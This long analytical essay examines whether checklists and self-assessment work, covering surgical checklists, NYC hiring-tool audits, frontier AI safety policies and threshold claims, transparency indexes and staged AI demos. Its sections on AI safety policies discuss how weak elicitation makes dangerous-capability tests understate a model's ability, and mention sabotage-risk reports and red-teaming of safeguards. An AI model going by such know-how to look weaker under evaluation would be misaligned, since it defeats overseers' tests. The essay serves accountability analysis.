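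Thousands of hospitals adopted the checklist, and Ontario's health ministry required its hospitals to publish how often they used it. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after they adopted the checklist. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, and either change could have been due to chance. Meanwhile, the province's hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations.

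The checklist may have reduced deaths, though people often cite this result as proof that it did nothing. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, which rules out anything like the halving in the original study. If the measured difference was real, it amounts to about 64 fewer deaths in three months.

One explanation is that surgical teams weren't doing what their hospitals reported. Lucian Leape of Harvard, who wrote the editorial that accompanied the Ontario results, raised this objection in The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. Observations in operating theatres elsewhere support him. *Compliance and Surgical Team Perceptions of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, a review of 26 studies, found that teams started the checklist in more than 90% of operations, but that the share they completed varied widely. Completion was lowest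 for sign out, at below 50%. Levy, Senter and Hawkins (2012), in *Implementing a surgical checklist*, found poor adherence to individual items at a children's hospital. Ontario's hospitals may therefore have reported truthfully that they used a checklist, even if their teams didn't do everything on it.

Urbach and colleagues also cite a Dutch hospital that made the checklist compulsory. Staff completed it fully in only 39% of operations, and the odds of death fell only for those patients. Much of the difference probably comes from which patients got the full checklist, because a team trying to save someone who is bleeding to death has less time for it. The result is therefore weaker support for the same explanation than it first appears.

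Another explanation is training. Most of the studies with large effects combined the checklist with extensive team training, which Ontario didn't require. However, 97 of the 101 hospitals used a special programme or course to introduce the checklist, so this explanation works only if those courses were much weaker than the training in the studies.

The original study may also have overstated the effect. Haynes and colleagues recorded how many patients received every step in a set of six basic safety steps, and the share rose from 34.2% to 56.7%. Even if those steps had prevented every death among patients who received all six, and the risk for everyone else had stayed the same, the death rate would have fallen only to about 1.0%, not the reported 0.8%. Something else probably contributed, such as better teamwork, patients receiving five steps instead of three, or luck, since the whole drop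 comes to about 24 deaths. Staff may also have worked more carefully because they knew they were in a study. The results held whether or not an observer was in the room, but the unobserved teams knew about the study too. At the four hospitals in rich countries, the fairest comparison with Ontario, the death rate fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could have been chance.

Urbach's team complained that nobody had shown the checklist to work in a randomised trial. A year later, *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) reported one from two Norwegian hospitals, where surgical departments began using the checklist in a random order. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, which was not statistically significant. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, found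 more mixed results. One American programme it covers, which included team training and coaching, cut infections after bowel surgery from 24.1% to 11.5%, but overall deaths stayed about the same.

The evidence suggests that the checklist helps teams that really use it, though by less than the first study found. Ontario's compliance figures did little to identify those teams. Nearly all of the large community hospitals reported 99% or 100%, so the figures would not have helped a patient choose between them. Thirty-seven of the 101 hospitals started using the checklist in the same month, shortly before public reporting became compulsory, which suggests that some cared more about the deadline than about the checklist.

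### Model cards and human reviewers

Nobody has measured an AI governance checklist this well. The closest large study is *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), which analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face. Model cards are short standard documents in which developers describe a model's training, test results, intended uses and limitations. Developers filled in the training section most consistently and were least likely to fill in the sections on evaluation, limitations and environmental impact.

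Many models on Hugging Face are hobby projects, so missing sections in their model cards aren't a serious failing, but which sections are missing most often is informative. Developers already know how the training went, whereas finding a model's limitations takes work and disclosing them may put users off. A completed section can also be uninformative. "This model may produce biased output" is true of every language model, so it doesn't help anyone choose between them.

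Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) worked with 48 practitioners to design a fairness checklist, described in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*. Fairness work at the time depended heavily on individual enthusiasts with little formal backing. A checklist could give them something to point to when a deadline approached, but Madaio and colleagues warned that its value would depend on the company's culture and on how well it fitted teams' existing practices.

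Human oversight is an especially easy box to tick. The EU's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems, and a company can show an inspector a named reviewer, a screen and an "override" button without showing that the reviewer catches mistakes. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Even among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to about 45%.

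If the software in such a clinic were right 90% of the time, the inexperienced reviewers would, at those rates, end up with the right category in 74% of cases, so the software would do better alone. The 74% shouldn't be applied directly to a real clinic, which has other safeguards, and the categories are partly a matter of judgement. But the example shows that adding a reviewer can make decisions worse while making the compliance file look better. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies require. He adds that requiring oversight gives governments cover for using faulty algorithms, much as a complaint procedure gave cover to the employers in Edelman's cases.

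AI checklists also have a problem that surgical checklists mostly don't, because what they describe keeps changing. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, recall that people assumed models that only produced text could not carry out multi-step plans. In early 2023, a program called AutoGPT did this by linking several copies of a model, and no internal audit had tested for it. Any boxes ticked before then accurately recorded the tests, but the tests no longer covered what people could do with the model.

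Manheim and colleagues consider internal audits insufficient and prone to becoming "safety-washing". They want a standing board to keep audit standards up to date, and they want auditors to examine how a company develops its models as well as the finished product. They argue that some dangers, such as tampered training data, are invisible in the finished model, just as nobody can tell whether a drug is safe by looking at the pill. That is a good argument for checking processes where outcomes can't be checked, although doing so seems to repeat the bank regulator's mistake of replacing an outcome with a process. The argument is weaker for auditing safety culture, which they also propose and which in aviation includes asking employees how important safety is to their work. Power would expect companies to become very good at producing the right answers. Manheim and colleagues draw on evidence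 from other industries and have no measurements of their own to settle the point.

### Items that bind

Checklists do catch omissions. Before the surgical checklist was introduced, two-thirds of patients in the eight hospitals missed at least one of six basic safety steps, although surgical teams would already have known all six. Written procedures also create records that outsiders can use against the organisation. In another case that Krieger and colleagues describe, a power company refused to promote a woman, citing its rule against employing relatives. The court ruled in her favour after finding that the promotion wouldn't have broken the rule as written, that the company had often ignored it for men, and that nobody had mentioned it to her until she complained. Without a written rule, the company's excuse would have been harder to disprove.

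That court compared the rule with what the company did, and a signature alone doesn't allow that comparison. A checklist item is much stronger if it names the version tested, the groups compared and the largest acceptable gap, because someone else can then repeat the test and may get a different result. The item should also expire when the system changes. Similarly, research on workplace diversity cited by Krieger and colleagues found that agreements with targets and timetables, for which employers were accountable, increased the number of women and minorities in management, while diversity training and networking programmes had little effect.

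Timing seems to matter as well. Surgical teams did best at the time out, when they could still prevent a mistake, and worst at the sign out, when the operation was over. A bias test scheduled for the week after launch will probably be done poorly too. Somebody also needs the authority to stop the launch if a check fails. Manheim and colleagues note that crewed spaceflight programmes gave more junior decision-makers greater power to veto when they noticed a problem.

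To test human oversight, the company can add known errors to the reviewer's queue and count how many the reviewer corrects. Airports test security staff this way by showing fake images of weapons on scanner screens. The checklist item then changes from "a person reviews each decision" to "reviewers catch nine planted errors in ten", which is much harder to meet by just giving someone a reviewer's title and an approve button.

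A buyer or regulator can also ask how often a checklist item has delayed a release or forced a change. Suppose a company has launched 40 systems and its bias check has never delayed or changed any of them. If each system had a 10% chance of a serious bias problem, and the check caught every such problem, all 40 would pass only about 1.5% of the time. The company may have been unusually careful before the checklist stage, in which case it should be able to show what it fixed.

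## Audit laws and safety policies that companies apply to themselves

A checklist loses most of its value if the company filling it in also decides whether it applies, because outsiders can't tell whether a blank form is legal or breaks the rules. Self-attestation, in which an organisation states that it meets a requirement with no outside check, is common in AI regulation, even in laws that seem to demand an independent audit. The best-studied example is a New York City law on hiring software.

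### What New York's hiring audits measure

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers software that scores, classifies or recommends job applicants. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for repeated violations.

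The auditor has to calculate an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

If a tool selects 60 of 200 men (30%) and 45 of 180 women (25%), the ratio for women is 25/30, or 0.83. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.4 can publish that figure, keep using the tool and still comply.

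Some tools only score applicants and leave the selection to a recruiter. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, which can miss a disparity in who gets selected. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 52 of the men and 48 of the women score above the median. The women's rate divided by the men's is 48/52, or 0.92. But the employer interviews only the 20 applicants with the highest scores, 16 men and 4 women, so the same ratio for interviews is 0.25. The employer would publish the 0.92 from a correctly performed audit.

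The law also leaves much to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that an audit can exclude some historical data, such as particular time periods, as long as the summary discloses this. The rules don't specify how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it, and they don't cover age or disability. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, list demographic coverage and data reliability among the problems they met while building software for these audits. They work for an auditing firm, which would benefit from broader audits, but anyone can confirm the gaps by reading the rules.

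### An exemption that nobody can see

The law applies only if a tool "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the city's narrow definition, this means that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule conclusions reached in other ways. An employer whose recruiters look at each application alongside the score can decide that the score is just one factor among several, and that the law therefore doesn't apply. It doesn't have to tell anyone about this decision. The recruiters may still follow the score nearly every time, much as the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment tended to follow the software.

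For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. A missing audit doesn't show whether an employer broke the law or was exempt from it, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". There could be about 18 audits because 5% of the employers used tools covered by the law and nearly all of those complied, or because 90% used such tools and one in twenty of those complied.

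Nearly all the audits they found reported impact ratios above 0.8. Most of the tools may have been fair, but selective publication could also produce this result. Suppose 100 employers commission audits, and 60 get good results and publish them. Of the other 40, only 4 publish, and the rest conclude that the law doesn't cover them. Then 60 of the 64 public audits (94%) look good, although 40% of the tools did badly. Some of the employers that didn't publish may have stopped using their tools, which would be a success for the law, but the public record would look the same either way.

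### What the state's auditors found

In December 2025, New York State's Comptroller published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews. The department had checked 32 companies and found one violation, while the state's auditors looked at the same companies and found 17 potential ones. GLACIS (2026), a compliance vendor's guide to state AI laws, also reports these figures. The 17 are only potential violations because of null compliance, since an auditor who finds no published report still has to find out how the employer uses its software.

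The department relied mainly on complaints, and it received two in two years. Few complaints would be expected even if violations were common, because applicants can't complain about a tool they don't know about. According to a newsletter from the Comptroller, which the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, the department also had particular trouble spotting violations when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or publish an audit.

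The department agreed to most of the audit's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. In August, a Washington Legal Foundation briefing for employers (2026) still listed the audit as one of three recent developments to know about. Another was an amendment to Illinois law, in force since January 2026, that forbids discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and requires employers to give notice of AI use. Because Illinois prohibits the discrimination itself, an employer gains less by arguing about how much weight a score carried, but someone still has to discover and prove the discrimination.

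The city has a similar problem with its own software. City & State (2026) covered a later report in which the Comptroller criticised the city for relying on its agencies to report which AI tools they use. A city spokesman replied that the latest annual list included a record number of tools. The record may well reflect better reporting, but it doesn't show how many tools the agencies left out.

Lawmakers could remedy null compliance fairly cheaply by requiring every large employer that uses hiring software to file a signed statement on whether the law covers it and why. Failing to file would then be a violation in itself, and inspectors could compare the stated reasons with what recruiters actually do.

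### Danger thresholds that developers set for themselves

The companies building the most capable AI models have more discretion than New York's employers. In a frontier safety policy, a developer describes abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as giving substantial help with biological weapons, and the safeguards it will put in place once a model has them. The developer sets these thresholds, designs and runs the tests, and judges the results. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar ones. Under a 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic could release a model if it judged that the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds or that the required safeguards were in place.

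A company wants a high score on a coding benchmark but a low one on a test for dangerous abilities, where a high score brings extra costs and delays. It can get a low score without cheating, by testing less thoroughly. In an October 2024 review on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, such as allowing several attempts or letting the model reason step by step. Leaving these out makes a model look weaker and therefore safer. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did this on purpose, and it disclosed the problem voluntarily.

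The same review found that Anthropic finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. In response, the company extended the deadline to six months so that teams would not have to rush. It judged that none of its lapses had posed more than minimal risk, and concluded that its policies needed more flexibility as well as better tracking. These judgements may be right, but a company that checks its own compliance and then relaxes its rules is unlikely to reassure many outsiders, even if its reasons are good.

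In May 2025, Anthropic also narrowed its security standard for more dangerous models, so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The company called this a minor revision. The old requirement may have been unrealistic, since stopping a skilled insider from stealing a model is extremely hard. But Anthropic relaxed it only eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard.

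By February 2026, Anthropic had trouble telling whether its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not, but acknowledged that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the model's sabotage risk, as if the model might have crossed the threshold. This is a sensible way to handle an uncertain test, because the decision to publish doesn't depend on a judgement that nobody can check.

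Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post published the same day, predicted that some readers would be upset about the move away from hard commitments. It pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy, and had said it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't adhering to similar ones. OpenAI's April 2025 framework similarly lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A promise that depends on competitors' behaviour still has some value, but it is weakest during a race, when people need it most.

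### Anthropic declares a threshold met

One threshold in the new policy concerns AI that speeds up AI research. It is met if Anthropic sees, or expects to see, AI capabilities advance as far in one year as they otherwise would in two, if automated research plausibly causes a substantial part of the difference, and if further acceleration seems likely. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold. The announcement was in an amendment to its S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public.

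*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the successive versions of the filing. In the first, from 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. In the second, a week later, it added that this had already occurred. In the third, it declared the threshold met, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" and not on current models. The day before, Anthropic had published a report concluding that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

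This announcement counts in favour of self-assessment, because a company that only wanted to look safe would be unlikely to make it. But Anthropic was about to sell shares, and investors may like to hear that its research is accelerating. American law also makes companies liable for misleading statements in a share-sale filing, so Anthropic had a reason to disclose this in the filing that it didn't have on its policy page. Zinner found no separate announcement on that page or in the company's newsroom.

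Outsiders can't check the determination because it rests on forecasts that Anthropic hasn't published. In the filing, Anthropic doesn't specify which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects or when. The evaluator METR had seen some of the unpublished evidence and disagreed with Anthropic about how to describe an earlier acceleration.

The filing added that Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications". The company's plans for this stage, set out in its policy, include recording all critical AI development work, using AI to watch for insider threats, and testing its safeguards more aggressively. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic wrote that it could not commit to following them unilaterally. One of the company's earlier goals was to build an internal system that finds ways around its safeguards at least as well as outside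 participants in its reward programme. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company planned to assess this through its own report, and marked the goal as completed in October, almost three months early.

Anthropic went ahead with the share sale. A week after the determination, it filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which offered 825 million shares at an expected $70 to $78 each, or about $58 billion to $64 billion in total. On 30 November, less than two weeks after the shares began trading, chief executive Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He said the company would also wait 14 days after training each model that advances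 the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

These steps are a sacrifice, and Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the company chose them itself, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes them as first steps towards legislation that he wants for the whole industry. Outsiders can see whether Anthropic releases a model, but they can't easily tell when it would otherwise have begun training one, so they mostly have to take the six weeks on trust.

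### Scoring companies on their promises

Several research teams have tried to measure from outside whether AI companies do what they promise. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on 30 indicators based on the eight commitments that companies made to the American government in 2023, using only information the companies had published. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. Companies did worst at protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, averaging 17%, and 11 of them scored zero.

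The score is better read as a measure of how much the public can verify. A zero here is another case of null compliance and doesn't prove that a company leaves its models unprotected. The paper acknowledges that companies may keep commitments without publishing evidence, and they have good reasons not to describe their security in detail. But 17% is still a bad result for public verification, since a company could have an outside firm confirm its security without publishing the details.

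The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures disclosure directly, using 100 yes-or-no indicators that cover how a company builds a model, what the model can do and how people use it. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) scored ten developers from public information, and they averaged 37 points. For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), the researchers asked 19 developers to submit reports. Fourteen did, and the average rose to 58. Much of the increase came from information companies had not published before, an average of 16.6 indicators each. The index therefore led companies to disclose more, although the 2024 average excludes the five developers that submitted nothing.

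In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average score fell back to 40. The researchers had also changed the indicators and added new companies, so the 18-point drop doesn't mean that the same companies disclosed that much less. Companies usually published results from tests of abilities and risks, but they disclosed less about methods, reproducibility, third-party involvement and whether test questions overlapped with training data, so readers lacked much of what they need to judge the results. The five scored members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, ranked in the middle. The researchers suggest that big companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one.

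These indexes are themselves checklists. A company gets the point for describing its risk tests whether the tests were good or bad, and it can assign a communications team to collect the missing points. IBM scored 95 on the Transparency Index in 2025, which doesn't mean that its models are the safest. I think this is only partly a problem for the index, because it sets out to measure disclosure. It is a bigger problem when people cite the ranking as evidence of safety, or when commitment scores treat a published document as proof of a practice.

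The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index tries to avoid the problem by having a panel of experts grade companies on the evidence. Its highest grade in July 2025 was a C+, for Anthropic. Experts can notice that a document lacks substance, but they too depend largely on what companies publish or say in survey responses.

### What newer laws leave to the company

The EU, California and New York have since made parts of these voluntary policies law. These laws mostly require companies to put their safety policies in writing and follow them, and let the companies decide what is safe.

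| Law | What the company decides | What others can do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | For most uses, whether its system meets the requirements | Authorities can demand its documents and investigate |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Its risk thresholds, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable | The Commission receives its reports and can test models |
| California's SB 53 | The contents of its safety framework, including thresholds | The state can seek fines if it breaks its framework or makes false statements |
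| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as in California | The state can seek fines for violations |

The EU's AI Act treats software for screening job applicants as high-risk, but it lets the provider carry out the required conformity assessment itself. The provider can also decide that its system is exempt because it performs only a narrow or preparatory task. This gap resembles the one in Local Law 144 but is smaller, because the provider must have written reasons ready for an inspector and a system that profiles people can't use the exemption.

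The Commission published the code of practice in July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers of the most capable models to show that they comply with the Act. It asks developers to use independent external evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find qualified evaluators. The developer makes the initial judgement about whether either exception applies.

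SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, describe any role outside evaluators played, and report serious incidents. It doesn't require an outside audit. GLACIS notes that the RAISE Act applies to frontier developers with revenue of at least $500 million.

### The case for letting developers judge

Self-assessment is partly a loophole that companies have lobbied for, but it also has practical advantages. Developers know how they trained a model, see its failures first and can test it months before release. An outside evaluator with two weeks of access may miss problems that an engineer on the project would notice in an hour. Policies also have to keep up with the technology. Anthropic has published eight versions of its policy in under three years, and few legislatures could revise a technical rule that often.

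But insiders miss things too. Anthropic admits in its filing that it didn't notice a significant acceleration in its research until afterwards. Knowing a system best is a reason to have the developer run the tests, but a much weaker reason to let the developer decide alone what result is good enough.

Amodei argues that voluntary policies also spread to other companies. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he reports that those companies then take more interest in the practice. This is plausible, and his evidence is his own experience of hiring.

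A better defence of these policies is that outsiders can catch a company breaking one it has published. After Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, readers pointed out two unclear passages, and the company clarified both. Zinner could follow the company's changing account of its threshold because the filings were public. Also that February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, and conceded that the wording was ambiguous. The Midas Project could make its accusation only because the framework was published, but OpenAI still got to explain what its own ambiguous wording meant.

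SB 53 gives such complaints more force, because California can now seek a fine when a large developer breaks its own framework. It also gives developers a reason to promise less. A company that commits to "two weeks of testing by an outside team" clearly breaks its framework if it stops after ten days, but it is almost impossible to show that a company has broken a promise of "appropriate testing." The law can address this by setting the minimum that a framework must promise, including who does the testing and what result stops a release.

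## How a product demo misleads a buyer

Outsiders can cite a published safety policy when a company breaks it, but a demo leaves little to cite. Buyers may well trust a demo more than a document anyway, because they have watched the product work. They may have watched the best of several takes, a task that happened to suit the product, a person working out of sight, or a feature that didn't exist yet.

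### One clean take

Suppose a system succeeds with probability $p$ on every run, and the runs are independent. Then

$$P(\text{at least one of } k \text{ runs succeeds}) = 1 - (1-p)^k, \qquad P(\text{all } k \text{ runs succeed}) = p^k.$$

Researchers call these two measures pass@k and pass^k. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) traces the first to a 2021 paper on models that write code, and the second to τ-bench, a 2024 test of customer service agents. A system that succeeds 70% of the time has a 99.8% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, but only a 2.8% chance of succeeding ten times in a row. One success is enough for a company filming a demo, but a shop that gets ten refund requests in a morning needs the agent to handle all ten correctly, and retrying doesn't help once the agent has sent the money to the wrong customer.

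Companies can also mislead buyers by editing the recording of a demo. In December 2023, Google released a video in which its new Gemini model seemed to hold a spoken conversation in real time about what it was being shown. The Decoder (2023) reported that there had been no voice interaction. Google had given the model written prompts and still images from the footage. In a footnote quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Google admits the Gemini AI demo hands-on video was staged*, Google disclosed only that it had reduced the delays and shortened the model's answers.

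Google defended the video. Robison (2023), in *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*, quotes Hsiao calling it "completely real" apart from the shortening. According to Android Authority, Oriol Vinyals, one of Gemini's leaders, pointed to a launch-day blog post that explained how the team had used the model. The Decoder accepted that Gemini had the underlying abilities. The answers may well have been genuine, but a buyer who wanted a live voice assistant could not tell from the video whether Gemini could be one. The footnote made this worse, because a viewer who read it would assume that Google had disclosed all the editing.

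### Tasks that suit the product

A seller can mislead a buyer through the choice of task, even without editing the demo. In March 2024, the start-up Cognition launched Devin. *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (Wu, 2024) described it as a tireless, skilled teammate. One launch video showed Devin completing a paid job from Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. The software developer Carl Brown responded with his own video. According to ITPro, he did the job in 36 minutes, while Devin spent six hours and failed. Brown also argued that the customer had asked for set-up instructions, not the code Devin wrote.

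*Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025) reports that a team at the AI company Answer.AI gave Devin 20 tasks from its own work. Devin succeeded at 3 and failed at 14, and the other 3 were inconclusive.

| Type of task | Tasks | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Creating a new project | 8 | 2 |
| Research | 3 | 1 |
| Analysing existing code | 4 | 0 |
| Modifying existing code | 5 | 0 |

Two of the three successes were the team's first two tasks, which included moving data from one well-documented program to another. If the team had stopped there, it would have reported a perfect record. If the three successes had fallen at random among the 20 tasks, there would have been a 1.6% chance that the first two tasks both succeeded. People therefore probably start with easy tasks even when no salesperson is choosing for them.

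The trial has weaknesses. The team apparently set no pass marks in advance, and it counted one research task as a success although the code was partly wrong. Several failures involved nbdev, a programming tool that Answer.AI relies on but most companies don't use. With only 20 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 5% to 36%. But an engineer at another company, Liquid AI, got a similar result a few weeks earlier. *Testing Devin* (tuliren, 2024) reports one full and one partial success in ten tasks, at a cost of $212.

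Cognition had published a figure close to these. At launch, it advertised that Devin solved 13.86% of the tasks on SWE-bench, about three times the previous best. Answer.AI's rate was 15%. The tasks were different, so the match is partly luck, but a buyer who ignored the video and read the score would have had roughly the right expectations. In its own review of the product's year, Cognition has since reported large improvements, including a doubling of the share of Devin's code changes that customers accept. The trials of 2024 and early 2025 are weak evidence about the Devin on sale now.

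### People behind the curtain

The shopping app Nate promised to use AI to complete purchases on any retail website with a single tap. In April 2025, American prosecutors charged its founder and former chief executive, Albert Saniger, with securities fraud and wire fraud. *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, summarises the indictment, which alleges that the app's true automation rate was "effectively zero". Hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre allegedly completed the purchases by hand while Saniger raised more than $40 million. He allegedly restricted access to the dashboard showing the automation rate and told staff the rate was a trade secret.

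None of this has been proven in court, and Saniger has pleaded not guilty (MLex, *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges*, 2025). The law firm Quinn Emanuel reports in *The First Real Test* that he responded to a critical news article in 2022 by saying people helped only with tasks such as payment risk, training data and "edge cases". The firm calls this the first case about AI disclosures to head for trial instead of a settlement. The court had set a status conference for 5 November 2026.

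CBS News reports that, according to the indictment, Saniger had investors' orders processed first to avoid suspicion. If so, investors who tested the app live, with shoes they chose themselves, would still have seen it work. A purchase is about equally likely to go through whether software or a fast clerk completes it, so a successful test gives a buyer almost no evidence of automation.

Other cases have ended without a trial. In January 2025, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what American companies tell investors, brought a case against Presto Automation, which sold an AI system for taking drive-through orders. State of AI's *AI-Washing Liability* reports that more than 70% of the orders needed help from workers in the Philippines and India. Quinn Emanuel recounts an older case, in which the SEC alleged that a prototype in a video from the truck maker Nikola seemed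 to be driving but was rolling down a slope. Nikola paid $125 million without admitting or denying the allegation.

Hidden labour is not always fraudulent, and robot makers now routinely use remote operators to collect training data. In October 2026, visitors to a New York park met an $89,000 humanoid robot from Faraday Future that was under remote human control, according to IBTimes UK's *An $89K AI Robot Is Learning to Interact With Humans in NYC* (2026). Remote control is a reasonable way to develop a robot, as long as nobody mistakes the operator's skill for the robot's.

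Robot makers often don't disclose in their promotional videos whether a person is controlling the robot. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026), from a small website, looked at ten videos from six makers. Three, all from Figure, were labelled as autonomous, one was partly labelled, and five had no label. The website couldn't check the tenth. Ten videos is a tiny sample, and a missing label doesn't prove that a person was in control. But a maker whose robot works autonomously has good reason to say so, and a buyer should ask when the maker doesn't.

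### Features that don't exist yet

Apple showed a more personal version of its Siri assistant in June 2024 and advertised it from that September, when the iPhone 16 went on sale. In March 2025, it delayed the features and withdrew the advertisements (MacRumors, *Apple to Pay $250 Million to Settle Class Action*, 2026). Nover's *Apple faces false advertising lawsuit over AI promises* cites a Bloomberg report that the technology was a "barely working prototype" when Apple began promoting it.

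Buyers sued that same month, and in May 2026 Apple agreed to pay $250 million. Apple admitted no wrongdoing in the settlement, CTV News reports, and no court has ruled on whether it misled anyone. The advertising industry's watchdog, the National Advertising Division, did conclude that Apple had falsely suggested the new Siri was "available now". Apple replied that it had released dozens of other AI features, according to IBTimes UK. It is also fighting a separate suit from shareholders, arguing that they made an "unsupported leap" in blaming fraud for a temporary fall in the share price, AppleInsider reports.

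The $250 million settlement was a small penalty for Apple. According to The Next Web, it covers roughly 36 million devices and offers $25 to $95 for each, but the total comes to only about $7 per device. Even at $25 each, the money would run out after 10 million devices, before any legal fees, so the terms make sense only if most owners never claim. Companies often announce unfinished features, and customers often like to know what is coming, but the practice becomes a problem when customers pay now for a feature the company has yet to build.

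### How often agents succeed every time

An AI agent that completes a task once may not complete it every time. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave AI agents 507 office tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim, and ran each task 20 times. A program checked whether each run had changed the right records and no others. Qwen3.8-27B, a small open model, succeeded in 51.7% of its runs. It completed 89.4% of the tasks at least once, but only 10.9% of them all 20 times. A seller could therefore film a success on many tasks that a customer could not rely on the model to complete.

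The strongest model, Claude Opus 5, succeeded in 66.5% of runs and completed 47.5% of the tasks in all 20 runs. If its chance of success had been 66.5% on every task, it would have completed only about 0.03% of them in all 20 runs. So there are many tasks it nearly always gets right and others it nearly always gets wrong. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) also warns that the formula $p^k$, for the chance of succeeding in all $k$ runs, holds only when runs are independent.

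Clustering helps a buyer who knows which tasks are safe, but it also lets a seller run one of those tasks live, unedited, as often as the audience likes. The choice of industry can matter as much as the choice of task. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 68.6% of runs on retail tasks and 8.3% on car insurance, so an insurer who had watched it handle a shop's refunds would have been badly misled about how well it handles insurance tasks.

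Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on general assistant tasks and customer service. They ran each task five times and scored its consistency as $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the share of runs that succeeded. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, because the measure is meant to separate consistency from skill. The score is 0 for a task that succeeds half the time and 0.16 for one that succeeds 70% of the time.

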